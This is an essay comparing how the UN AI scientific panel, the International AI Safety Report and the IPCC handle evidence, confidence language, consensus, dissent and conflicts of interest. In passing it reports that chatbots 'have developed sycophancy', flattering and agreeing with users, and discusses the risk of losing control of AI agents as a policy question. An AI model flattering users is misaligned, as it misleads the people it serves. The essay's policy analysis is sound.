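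Research since the UN Panel's report has mostly supported the trend, while raising more doubts about what it means:

- In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data. They did not dispute the exponential growth. But they found that for AI systems, tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.
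- A pseudonymous blogger, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much uncertainty about human times matters. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less stable, and rose by 28 to 47% when the analysis took people's failed attempts into account.
- METR released a new set of tests on 20 November, with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. In one test, AI systems had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider a single one useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

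The UN Panel was right that the tasks were getting longer very quickly, and it kept the important qualification that the finding concerns "certain software tasks". But it left out the 50% success rate and did not explain that "length" means the time a person would need. Some readers will probably think that AI systems can work unattended for that long.

In its next sentence, the Panel predicts that if the rate continues, AI agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. The METR paper makes a similar prediction but adds a second condition, that the results carry over to real software work. The Panel left out that condition, which is the more doubtful of the two.

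The Safety Report presents the same kind of evidence differently, stating that AI agents can "reliably" complete some tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour. This probably reflects METR's 80% horizon. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, one of the best models of late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 173 minutes, and a fifth of that is about 35 minutes. Half an hour and nearly three hours can both be correct descriptions of the same model, so a summary needs to state the success rate. Even 80% is a generous standard for "reliably", since a system that fails one time in five would be useless for many jobs.

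The UN Panel could improve its sentence without making it much longer. It could write, "On software tasks that a computer can mark, the length of task that leading systems complete about half the time, measured by how long people take, has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2023."

### Relying on evidence from the companies

The doubling time is also part of the Umeå researchers' main complaint about evidence. The UN Panel criticises a system in which companies largely assess their own products, but Tucker and colleagues argue that the Panel's own claims about capabilities rest heavily on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence", including this figure. They accept some use of company data but object that the Panel never explains how it corrects for the source.

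METR is a poor example of the problem because it doesn't build AI models, so it was not grading its own products. It chose the tasks, timed the people and ran the tests itself, and it published enough data for outsiders to check the results. The paper appeared in the peer-reviewed proceedings of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. METR does have some ties to the industry, since it needs companies' cooperation to test unreleased models, and one of the paper's authors had moved to Anthropic. These ties may be what the critics mean by "developer-adjacent".

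Their objection is stronger elsewhere in the report. The UN Panel includes a long box on the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, and its source for the project that used the model is Anthropic's own announcement. The panel gives no source for the claim that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Only part of the box draws on an outside user of the model, Mozilla, which reported fixing 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. A company that publishes such results may sincerely mean them as a warning, but it is also advertising a powerful product.

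The best reply is that developers are often the only ones with the evidence. If the Panel ignored everything from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, governments would know less about the most capable models and probably learn about the dangers later. The Panel can use company evidence and still ask for better evidence without contradicting itself.

This is a reason to use the evidence, but not to present it without a label. The Safety Report already has a simple solution, which is to put an asterisk on many of its references, apparently to mark material from AI companies. The asterisk appears on the references for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but not on those for Apertus, a public Swiss model, or AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind described in a peer-reviewed journal. The UN Panel's list has no such marks, and adding them would take a few hours.

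### How to say how sure you are

The IPCC has a standard vocabulary for confidence. Its authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Based on both ratings, they assign the finding a level of confidence, from very low to very high. When they can estimate a probability, they use a separate scale, on which "very likely" means at least 90%, "likely" means at least 66%, and "exceptionally unlikely" means at most 1%.

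The UN Panel does not use either scale. It says that something "may" happen or is "potentially accelerating", and readers have to guess how confident it is. It lists seven areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, such as economy-wide productivity and the AI supply chain. This is useful, but it leaves the rest of the report looking equally certain.

The Safety Report's executive summary also uses ordinary words. Bengio and colleagues call it "plausible" that by 2030 AI progress will slow down, continue at the same rate, or accelerate dramatically. They add forecasts and four scenarios in a later chapter, but they don't say in the summary which outcome is most likely.

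A precise probability of an AI catastrophe could give officials a false sense of how much scientists know. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on the best way to model AI risks. Engineers can list most of the ways a nuclear reactor might fail and estimate how likely each one is, but nobody has such a list for an AI system that can do many kinds of task in unpredictable settings.

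But that argument applies to the likelihood scale, and the scales for evidence and agreement don't require probabilities. Experts applying them to METR's work might find robust evidence and high agreement that the time horizon has grown exponentially on tasks that a computer can mark. There is only limited evidence, and much less agreement, that the trend carries over to ordinary office work. Other experts might choose different ratings, but they would have something specific to argue about. The Umeå researchers recommend that the UN Panel adopt this kind of calibrated language, which seems the easiest of their proposals to carry out.

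### Speed and review

The IPCC takes six to seven years to complete a cycle of reports, which would be too slow for AI. Even at the slowest rate in the UN Panel's range, one doubling every seven months, the tasks AI can complete would become more than a thousand times longer in six years. Both AI bodies therefore publish a main report about once a year, and their Key Updates and thematic briefs can shorten the wait to a few months or even weeks.

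The IPCC spends much of its extra time on checking. Experts review a first draft, experts and governments review a second, and the authors have to answer every comment. Government delegates then approve the summary line by line, which can catch unclear wording but also lets governments weaken the text. The Safety Report goes through a faster version of the same review, without the line-by-line approval. The UN Panel went without most of these steps for its first report.

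The effects are visible in the text. The UN Panel describes a "1,000% surge" in the discovery of Firefox vulnerabilities, but by its own figures discoveries rose from between 20 and 30 a month to 423, an increase of at least 1,300%. The reference list includes the 2026 Safety Report twice, under different numbers, and repeats several other works. The duplicates suggest that members wrote sections separately and had little time to combine them. These errors are harmless on their own, but they make it reasonable to wonder whether there are others that are harder to spot.

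Shorter reports can be easier to check, because a brief on one subject needs only a few specialist reviewers. The UN Panel has suggested briefs on topics including the environment, child safety and how well governance measures work. These subjects change more slowly than AI models' abilities, so a few extra weeks of outside review would do little harm.

Figures that change quickly need updating between reports. METR keeps its time horizons on a web page with a dated list of changes, so when it corrected its modelling mistake in March 2026, it could update the figures right away. The UN Panel has promised to update its report "progressively throughout the year". If it maintains its main statistics the way METR does, it can focus the annual report on questions that benefit from longer study.

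## How do they reach consensus, and what happens when members disagree?

Experts can read the same studies and disagree about what they mean, so every assessment body needs a rule for deciding what to include in its report. Depending on that rule, the same disagreement can lead to a firm warning, a vague one or none.

### Four ways to settle a disputed sentence

The Safety Report's Chair tries to bring the Expert Advisory Panel to agreement, but has the final say. Under the UK government's 2024 procedures, panel members then see a near-final version. Those who still disagree can ask to have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix, a right the writers do not have.

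The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports a "broad consensus". In a disclaimer at the front of its first report, the Panel says that no member has to endorse every point, and that members affirm "their broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings". "Unilateral" is presumably a slip for "unanimous". The same slip appears in a nearly identical disclaimer in *Governing AI for Humanity*, by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, so the Panel seems to have reused the older text. But it replaced the older group's odd phrase "majority consensus", which implies that more than half the members agreed, with one that doesn't imply any particular number.

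Governments have final approval of the IPCC's summaries. Their delegates meet with lead authors for several days and go through each summary one sentence at a time. If a delegation objects, the chair looks for wording that everyone can accept, sometimes by sending the delegations that disagree into a smaller group. The authors check that the new wording still matches the underlying chapters, which governments do not edit line by line. Delegates usually keep negotiating until nobody objects, but if they cannot agree, a government can put its differing view on record.

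*Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) credits this procedure with securing political support from all 195 participating governments. It also lists drawbacks: the procedure is slow, brings political negotiation into a scientific summary, and may let governments shape what the summary emphasises or softens.

The fourth rule exists only as a proposal. While governments were still negotiating the design of the UN Panel, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested splitting the work between a committee of 15 to 20 independent experts and an advisory council of 40 governments. The experts would write the annual report and agree on it by consensus, including every credible position on an issue. Any government on the council could then add a footnote of dissent, but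 changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority of the council. The council would approve the finished report by consensus or, if it could not reach one, by a two-thirds majority.

Morse and colleagues, who wrote the proposal for an AI governance group at Oxford, compare the footnotes to the reservations that countries attach to treaties. They chose voting over the IPCC's method mainly because an annual report leaves little time for negotiation. The General Assembly did not adopt their design, and the UN Panel has no council of governments.

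### One invented vote under all four rules

Suppose a body has 40 members and its draft contains the sentence, "There is a serious risk that people will lose control of a highly capable AI agent within ten years." Thirty members accept it, seven reject it because they think it relies too much on staged laboratory tests, and three are undecided.

| Rule | Who fills the 40 seats | What readers would probably see | What the rule favours |
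|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report | Government nominees who advise the Chair | The sentence as the Chair words it, with up to seven notes of dissent | Clarity |
| UN Panel | Independent experts | The sentence on its own, with a general disclaimer at the front of the report | A united message |
| IPCC | Governments | A weaker sentence that all 40 can accept, or no sentence | Political acceptance |
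| Proposal by Morse and colleagues | Governments | The experts' sentence, with up to seven footnotes of dissent | Clarity and speed |

Under the Safety Report's rule, the count of 30 to 7 is only advice to the Chair. The Chair would probably keep the sentence but could also soften or cut it, and then the 30, rather than the 7, would have the right to add notes. The result is likely to be clear because one person is responsible for the wording, but it also depends heavily on who that person is.

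The outcome is hardest to predict under the UN Panel's rule. Three-quarters of the members agree, which many people would call a broad consensus. If the co-chairs took that view, they could publish the sentence unchanged, and the disclaimer would cover the seven who reject it. But because the disclaimer covers every sentence in the report, a reader could not tell whether this one had the support of all 40 members or only 30, or whether members had already weakened it.

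Under line-by-line approval, seven objections would be more than enough to block the sentence. The delegates might settle on something like "Some studies suggest that controlling highly capable AI agents could become more difficult." All 40 governments would then have accepted the wording, so none could easily disown it later. The new wording is more cautious about the evidence, but it weakens a warning that most members supported.

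The two-thirds rule protects the experts' draft. Changing the sentence takes 27 of the 40 votes, and the opponents have at most ten, even if all three undecided governments join them. The sentence stays, and the seven can add footnotes. However, the whole report also needs 27 votes, so 14 governments acting together could block it, and they could threaten to do so unless the others agreed to change the sentence.

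The proposal works well in this example partly because the experts have already agreed on the sentence. If the experts themselves had split 30 to 7, the council's vote would come too late to help, and they would need their own rule for handling disagreement.

### Why the UN Panel had to write its own rules

The UN General Assembly told the UN Panel to elect co-chairs and let it set up working groups, but did not tell the members how to settle a disagreement.

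In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke attributes this to a political compromise. Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The bloc wanted governments to have a loose channel for giving the Panel guidance on its administration and governance, Oweke writes, but richer countries strongly opposed any channel through which governments might influence it. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution and left the rest to the Panel.

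The IPCC and IPBES, its counterpart for biodiversity, each have a plenary, a meeting of all member governments that sets rules on matters such as decision-making and the approval of reports. A smaller group of officers mainly applies those rules. The UN Panel has no plenary, so, as Oweke points out, its co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write the rules as well as apply them. They had to do this while rushing to finish the first report, and most members had little experience of UN procedure.

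The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not seem to have published any rules of procedure. Its website's menu had no page for them when it released its report in July 2026, and its FAQ gives no voting threshold. A week after the release, Tucker and colleagues complained that the Panel had not explained how it decides on content when members disagree. They asked it to publish its threshold for consensus and how it handles minority views.

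Other bodies have done this with a fairly short text. The European Union's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025) requires the expert group it governs under the EU's AI Act to have rules on voting. Members adopt the rules by simple majority, in agreement with their secretariat, and must review them at least every two years. The rules must also cover a "silence procedure", in which a proposal normally passes unless someone objects before a deadline. Something similar might suit the UN Panel's volunteers, who cannot easily meet to vote on every paragraph.

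The missing rules matter even more for thematic briefs, which the UN Panel writes faster than its annual reports. Oweke expects the briefs to get less scientific scrutiny. Without published rules, readers can't tell whether all 40 members have approved a brief or only the few who know the subject.

### How the two bodies report disagreement

The Safety Report's procedures require it to state where experts agree and to explain "where and why" they disagree, across the whole field and not only among contributors. As Computer Weekly reported, the interim edition described differing opinions on large-scale unemployment, AI-enabled terrorism and loss of control.

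The first full edition, for example, describes three positions on loss of control over AI. Some experts think it is unrealistic, others expect it to happen, and a third group thinks it is modestly likely but could do enough damage to justify attention now. The 2026 edition also reports disagreement about jobs. Some economists expect new work to make up for the jobs that AI replaces, while others expect automation to push down employment and wages.

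This is useful to a minister, who learns that some experts believe in the risk and others dismiss it. But it leaves out how many experts hold each view. The three-part description would read the same if nine in ten AI researchers took one position and a handful took another. It also does little to help the minister choose between the positions, because that would require some account of the evidence each group finds convincing.

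The UN Panel treated loss of control differently. In its section on AI agents, it says that the risk of losing control of one or more agents "grows significantly" as they become more autonomous, and that current oversight cannot adequately manage this. The paragraph cites no studies and does not mention that some experts doubt the risk, even though the Panel describes its job as documenting disagreements as well as consensus. The Panel may well be right, and the incidents of 2026 have made the doubters' position harder to defend.

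Tucker and colleagues had this kind of writing in mind when they accused the Panel of presenting a "smoothed broad consensus". In their view, 40 experts from different disciplines and regions are bound to disagree, and showing those disagreements is much of the reason to have such a panel. Two days earlier, Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) had praised the report's "unity and cohesion" and the high degree of scientific consensus the experts had reached in so little time.

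The charge of smoothing is fair for loss of control but not for the whole report. The Panel is quite open about disagreement in economics, where it sets very different forecasts side by side:

- Conservative estimates are that AI will add less than 1% over ten years to total factor productivity, a measure of how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital.
- Intermediate estimates are that GDP will be 5% to 7% higher after ten years.
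- In one scenario of full automation, output rises roughly tenfold while real wages fall sharply.

The Panel also explains what the experts disagree about. It cites a large survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters, who gave estimates for several scenarios of AI progress. Most of the disagreement was within the scenarios rather than between them, so the experts would still disagree about the economic effects even if they knew how fast AI would advance, because they have different views on how labour markets will absorb it. For governments, this suggests that better data on hiring and wages would resolve more of the disagreement than another forecast of AI capabilities.

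The Panel treats elections less consistently. In one chapter, it writes that there are documented cases of deepfakes "heavily" influencing elections, without mentioning any dispute. In a later chapter, it describes several cases of apparent AI interference but adds that some experts contest that description, so the examples only "may" point to a pattern.

These are all disagreements among researchers in general. The Panel reports no disagreement among its own members, so readers can't tell whether the unity that Fudan University praised came from real agreement, compromise, or members deciding not to object to a text they had little time to discuss.

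### A definition that not everyone accepts

Agreed wording can also settle an argument without showing that there was one. The best example is the UN Panel's definition of AI, which Salvaggio compares with three earlier definitions:

| Document | Where a system's objectives come from | How it describes autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation, 2019 | "Human-defined objectives" | Systems "are designed to operate" with varying levels of it |
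| OECD Recommendation, revised 2023 | "Explicit or implicit objectives" | Systems "vary" in it |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Explicit or implicit objectives" | A system "is designed to operate" with varying levels of it |
| UN Panel, 2026 | No mention of objectives | Systems have "varying degrees" of it |

The people who set the objectives and design the system in the OECD's first definition have disappeared from the UN Panel's.

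Salvaggio worries that this changes who seems responsible when something goes wrong. For instance, the Panel wrote that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", meaning a habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. Salvaggio replies that companies strengthened this habit through their training methods and then released the products anyway. The Panel's sentence might lead a lawmaker to fund research into why chatbots flatter people, while Salvaggio's might direct attention to the companies' decision to release the chatbots.

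There is a reasonable case for the Panel's wording too. Developers do not specify everything a model ends up doing, and much of the concern about AI agents is that they do things nobody asked for. A definition that mentions only human-defined objectives fits these cases badly. The OECD dropped "human-defined" in 2023, well before the UN Panel existed, which weakens Salvaggio's suggestion that the definition reflects Bengio's concern with existential risk. Salvaggio offers no evidence from the drafting to support this suggestion.

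So the choice of words depends on a real dispute about how far an AI system's makers determine its behaviour. Velasco and colleagues, writing for the UN's own university, observe that there is no scientific consensus yet on what AI really is. The Panel partly acknowledges this by calling AI "a moving target" and adding "broadly speaking" to its definition. But it doesn't mention that other definitions give people a larger role, or explain why it departed from them.

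It could have avoided most of the problem with a few more words, for example by defining AI systems as "machine systems that people design and train, and that can act in ways their developers did not intend". Both sides could probably have accepted that. If not, a footnote could have given the alternative.

### Does consensus produce the lowest common denominator?

Critics often complain that consensus gives the most reluctant member a veto, so the text contains only what that member will accept. Manushya Foundation, a campaign group, made a similar complaint about the UN Panel, saying its first report pointed to a "bland conclusion".

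The IPCC is the best test of whether consensus always leads to the lowest common denominator, because its rule is so demanding. Its members include major oil exporters, yet its central finding has become much firmer over time. In 1995, governments approved the statement that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". In 2021, they approved a summary describing human influence on warming as "unequivocal". According to Velasco and colleagues, the IPCC's assessments formed the scientific foundation for the Paris Agreement, which would be surprising if the approval process had stripped them of substance.

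The complaint has more support on other subjects. In 2014, governments reviewing the summary of the IPCC's report on reducing emissions removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. Some governments worried about how others might use the figures in climate negotiations, though nobody had shown that the figures were wrong. The scientists kept the material in the full report.

Scientists can also produce a weak text without pressure from governments, because agreeing on what everyone can measure may leave out what matters most. In 2007, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. This range left out any future speeding-up of ice flow in Greenland and Antarctica, because the IPCC thought scientists understood it too poorly to put a number on it. The summary stated the omission, but readers could easily take 59 centimetres as the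 worst case. The next report, in 2013, gave a range of 26 to 82 centimetres, mainly because scientists could model the ice better by then. The two ranges aren't strictly comparable, because they use slightly different periods and emissions scenarios.

The climate record therefore does not support the simple form of the claim. Strong evidence can produce a strong consensus, even when some members would prefer a different answer. Consensus seems to work worse for findings that are politically awkward or still very uncertain. AI has many findings of both kinds, and the field has not had decades to build agreement, as climate science has. Oweke adds that even the IPCC's approval meetings have grown more difficult as climate change has become more politicised.

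The UN Panel's first report doesn't fit the complaint well either. Its members include employees of large AI companies, yet they agreed to warn of possible "catastrophic outcomes" and of the risk that concentrated AI power could enable "authoritarian capture". Neither warning is bland. Manushya Foundation mainly wanted the Panel to name corporate ownership and the business model of large technology companies as its central finding. Data on market concentration can inform that argument, but the conclusion is also political, and a panel with a non-prescriptive mandate would probably have avoided it under any voting rule.

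Watering down a sentence to satisfy a minority is a different problem from smoothing over a disagreement, where a panel may print the majority's view at full strength and leave out the minority's. The UN Panel's paragraph on loss of control looks more like smoothing over.

### The case for printing the disagreement

Notes of dissent can help with both problems. A member who can add a note has less reason to fight for weaker wording, so the majority can say what it thinks, and readers still learn that some members disagree and why. Notes should also help a report stay credible if the majority turns out to be wrong. If the seven sceptics in the invented case were proved right about the laboratory tests, the body could point out that it had reported their doubts. If it had printed only the majority's sentence, critics could use the mistake to attack the whole report.

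Velasco and colleagues note that scientific institutions have often rewarded certainty and discouraged open discussion of risks, which slows the use of new findings in policy. A panel that treats disagreement as a failure will tend to hold off until the evidence is clear, and with AI that could take longer than governments can wait.

The main argument against dissent notes is that they can make a small minority look larger than it is. A footnote from one member takes up as much space as a footnote from seven, and a company or government that dislikes a finding will quote the footnote. If members could attach a note to every sentence, the report would also be tiring to read, and busy officials would probably skip all the notes.

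Reporting how many members hold each view would deal with much of this. In the invented case, the note could read, "Thirty of 40 members support this statement. Seven do not, because they think it relies too heavily on staged tests. Three are undecided." Officials would then know the size of the disagreement and the reason for it. The body could limit such notes to its most important findings, perhaps ten or so in each report.

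The UN Panel could report how many members disagreed and why, without naming them. Names would help readers check for conflicts of interest, but some members would probably be less willing to disagree, since they have employers and live under governments that may care how they vote. Reporting a count with reasons seems like the better place to start, and the Panel could do so in its 2027 report without asking the General Assembly for anything.

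## Are they independent of companies, donors and governments?

The experts who write these reports have employers, research funders and home governments, some of which have a stake in the conclusions. A conflict of interest exists when a private interest could affect someone's judgement in an official role, whether or not it does. A conflict therefore doesn't prove that a report is biased, but it makes it important that outsiders can check.

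### Company employees on the UN Panel

Oweke points out that four of the UN Panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. He or she doesn't name them, but from the United Nations list of members they appear to be Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce. No member lists a post at OpenAI or Anthropic.

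More than four members have business interests in AI. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that builds its own AI models. Román Orús co-founded Multiverse Computing and still works there, Tuka Alhanai is a founding partner of an AI services firm, and Awa Bousso Dramé is chief executive of CoastGIS. Three more members founded or co-founded technology companies, including Jian Wang, who started Alibaba Cloud. The short biographies don't cover shares, consulting fees or research grants, although industry pays for much of the research on AI.

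A company can influence its employees without giving them orders. Someone who wants to keep a job at Meta may hesitate to push for harsh wording about Meta. Oweke notes that critics have accused some of the four firms of suppressing their own staff's unfavourable research. People who build AI systems may also find their industry's test results more convincing than outsiders would.

Governments anticipated this problem and strengthened the rules as they negotiated. The UN General Assembly's second revised draft, from June 2025, only "encourages" candidates to disclose their interests. The third makes disclosure compulsory, and the fourth, from July, adds the limit of two members from the same organisation. Members must also keep their declarations up to date, as seven civil society groups had asked in ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025).

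According to *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), the UN assessed the candidates' declarations before nominating anyone and, where necessary, agreed on measures such as recusal, which keeps a member out of work on a certain subject. But the resolution does not require the UN to publish the declarations, and Tucker and colleagues found none published when the first report came out. Readers of that report therefore could not tell whether any members had been recused, or who they were and from which subjects.

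There is no public evidence that a company employee changed the first report. The Panel also criticised developers for largely assessing their own products, which a group controlled by the industry would be unlikely to do. Both points are only weak reassurance, because the Panel has not published drafts or records of its discussions.

### Should company employees be allowed to serve?

The simplest rule would be to exclude the four members. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* describes research that drew lessons from the tobacco, drug and oil industries, including the need to separate public and private interests. Applied strictly, that lesson would remove them.

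A panel without company researchers would know less about how companies train and test their models, which is the usual argument for including them. The loss may be smaller than it sounds, because employees usually owe their companies confidentiality and can't share the most useful things they know. But they can still help the Panel judge which published claims are plausible, which matters when so much of the evidence comes from developers.

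A ban on company employees would also exclude some of the people who see AI's effects in poorer countries, and the Panel is already short of them. Tadesse, for example, leads a Microsoft lab in Kenya and is one of only a few members who work in Africa.

Recusal is a milder option, but it suits narrow subjects better than broad ones. If Barral had to leave the room whenever the Panel discussed something that Google sells, she could contribute little to a report about general-purpose AI. A more practical rule would let company employees supply evidence and comment on drafts, but not decide on findings that directly affect their employers.

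The Safety Report is already close to independent of companies, because they take part mainly as reviewers. It names those companies and lists its contributors' affiliations, but a professor's affiliation does not show whether they own shares in an AI company or consult for one.

### Donors and the Byline Times investigation

A donor could influence the UN Panel without asking for changes to the text, for example by offering to pay for a thematic brief on one subject but not another. Members might also avoid a topic for fear of losing a donor's money. The Panel has only four donors, so offending any of them would be risky.

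The main protection against donor influence is disclosure. The third draft of the resolution added a requirement, missing from the second, that donations be made public. The Panel has named its donors, but Tucker and colleagues argue that naming them "is not the same as managing their influence". They want to know how much each donor gave, how much of it was cash, and whether the money came with conditions. They also find it awkward that a panel warning about concentrated AI power depends on money from three rich governments and a fund that originated in technology wealth.

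In September 2026 the British news outlet Byline Times reported that the UN Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI companies it assesses (Ahmed, 2026). According to the article's headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in response. No other news organisation seems to have independently confirmed the findings.

At least one of these bodies may have a donor that stands to gain from an AI company's success. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists the Omidyar Network Fund among its donors. In 2024 the Omidyar Network announced that it had bought shares in Anthropic, according to a Guardian disclosure quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative American outlet. The disclosure doesn't give the size of the investment. It also doesn't show whether Omidyar still held the shares in 2026, or whether the same legal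 entity bought them and supported the Panel.

This alone does not show that the Panel's findings were affected. The report's long box on Anthropic's Mythos model relies heavily on the company's own announcement, which could be read as a sign of influence, but a model with unusual hacking abilities was an obvious subject, whoever was paying. The box also gives governments a reason to supervise Anthropic more closely, which an investor might not welcome. Tucker and colleagues, who wrote before the investigation, called the missing details about funding "not evidence of capture".

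The UN's acknowledgement is not an admission of influence either. Almost any panel that takes outside money will have some conflicts of interest, and it should be judged on whether the people in charge knew about them and did anything. The UN could have avoided some of the embarrassment if its July report had described its donors' AI investments. Such a disclosure can be short. Tech Policy Press, which published the Umeå researchers' critique, has also received Omidyar grants and discloses them in one sentence below the article.

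The Umeå researchers also want donors to pay into a common pool, or into ring-fenced funds, so that no government funds a particular piece of work. This would stop donors from choosing subjects. It would do less to reduce the Panel's dependence on a few donors, which only more donors or money from the UN's regular budget could fix.

### The negotiation over a channel for governments

In the 2025 negotiations, governments mostly agreed that the UN Panel should be independent of technology companies. Developing countries wanted a loose channel for governments to guide the panel, but richer countries opposed it. Developing countries also asked for more involvement in nominating experts, Oweke writes.

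CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* and CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describe the first two versions of the text. Together with the later drafts, they show how far the role of governments shrank in five months:

| Version, 2025 | Who chooses the experts | How governments can reach them afterwards |
|---|---|---|
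| Zero draft, March | The Secretary-General appoints 20 | A committee of 40, elected by the General Assembly, contributes to the Panel's work |
| First revision, May | A committee of 20 appoints 40; governments elect half of the committee | A "Plenary on AI" meets twice a year and gives the Panel input |
| Second revision, June | The Assembly appoints 40 from the Secretary-General's list, which must consider governments' nominations | One discussion a year in the Assembly |
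| Fourth revision, July | The same, but without the reference to governments' nominations | Up to two discussions a year |
| Final resolution, August | The same, with the reference to governments' nominations restored | Up to two discussions a year |

The civil society groups feared that the elected committee in the zero draft could "mediate or neutralise the substance of the Panel's outputs". Their fear was reasonable, given what governments have done to some of the IPCC's summaries. The final resolution lets governments give their views to the co-chairs in the Assembly, but gives them no say over the Panel's text.

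The developing countries also had a reasonable case. They have few large AI companies or well-funded laboratories through which to shape the debate, and a formal channel is at least visible to everyone. Without one, governments can still influence the Panel by nominating candidates, paying for its work or talking to members informally, and rich countries can do the last two more easily. Spain, one of the three donor governments, also co-led the negotiations and, according to Digital Watch, offered to host the Panel's first in-person meeting. None of this is improper, but few of the 134 countries in the developing bloc could afford similar contributions.

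### Members' ties to their own governments

Members promise to take no instructions, but they can still share a government's outlook. Some also hold official roles at home. Yutaka Matsuo, for example, chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Neznamov chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission.

The General Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to two. Ukraine abstained and raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert Russia had nominated. Digital Watch does not name the expert, but Neznamov is the only Russian on the Panel. The case combines company and government pressure, because the Russian state owns a majority of Sberbank.

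The United States voted against the appointments. Its representative, Lovelace, told the Assembly that authoritarian governments might influence international bodies of this kind and complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, the Inquirer reported. The worry about influence seems exaggerated for this Panel, since China and Russia together have three of the 40 seats. The complaint about transparency is stronger, because although the UN published its selection criteria and named the organisations that reviewed candidates, it does not seem to have explained why it chose these 40 people from 2,600 candidates.

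The Safety Report depends much more heavily on one government, the UK, which directs enquiries about the interim edition to an email address at its science department. The UK wants AI companies to invest in the country, so it has an interest in how the report describes them. The main protection for the report's independence is the Chair's final say over the text.

### The UN's own interests

The UN also has a stake in AI policy. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, three UN bodies, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the ITU and UNESCO, reviewed the candidates for the Panel. All three now supply staff to the Panel's secretariat, so the organisations that support the experts also helped to pick them.

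Oweke writes that governments meant to limit the UN to administrative and logistical help, and that they were unwilling to put the digital office in charge of the secretariat. UN bodies compete for mandates and shrinking donations, and some give advice that serves their own interests. The zero draft named the digital office as one source of staff, but the UN General Assembly left it out of the final resolution. The office ended up coordinating the secretariat anyway. According to the Panel's FAQ, the secretariat's role includes "other substantive support as requested by the Panel", which goes beyond administration and logistics.

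The UN's leaders promote policies of their own. In February 2026 Guterres called for a $3 billion Global Fund on AI to pay for skills, data and computing power in developing countries, the Daily Tribune (2026) reported. The Panel published its first report five months later. According to Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration*, the Panel proposed a UN-facilitated AI fund in response to the concentration of AI.

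If that is a fair reading, a panel with a non-prescriptive mandate endorsed a policy of its host organisation. This doesn't show that anyone applied pressure. The UN's High-Level Advisory Body had already recommended a global fund in 2024, and experts from poorer countries have their own reasons for wanting one. The Panel could have avoided the suspicion by presenting the evidence on whether such funds work and leaving the proposal to Guterres.

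Companies also have their own access to the UN. On the day the Panel published its report, news broke that the UN and the ITU were setting up an AI for Good Global Commission, according to Common Dreams. Its co-chairs are the president of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, where Savarese works. The commission is separate from the Panel, but it makes the UN harder to present as a neutral host.

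Tucker and colleagues want a "clear firewall" between the secretariat and the Panel's scientific work. The three people who help with drafting answer to the Panel on content, which provides a partial one. The report doesn't mention a similar rule for the nine rapporteurs from other UN bodies, whose role would usually be to summarise discussions. The UN could extend the rule to them. It could also move the whole secretariat to the United Nations University, which is mainly a research body and already employs those three.

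### What other scientific bodies disclose

Most established scientific committees ask their members to declare their interests, but they differ in who sees the declarations. Tucker and colleagues give three examples:

- The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines for the EU, puts each expert's declaration in a searchable public database.
- The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports.
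- The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

The UN Panel's approach is closest to the IPCC's, though it apparently has no standing committee on conflicts of interest. The Umeå researchers think it should create one and move towards the medicines agency's model, with an itemised declaration for every member. They also want rules on recusal and attention to balance in the teams that write each part.

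The medicines agency may be too strict a model for the UN Panel. The agency's experts help decide whether a company can sell a drug, so the company could make a lot of money from a hidden payment to one of them, whereas the Panel can't block sales. The Panel's members also come from 37 countries, and in some of those, publishing a person's finances could be dangerous.

Companies have to obey a regulator even if they distrust it, while a panel without legal power has little to rely on except trust. The Panel could publish each member's employers, AI-related shareholdings, consulting work and main research funders, but leave out the sums and anything about family. That would answer most of an outsider's questions without revealing much about members' private lives.

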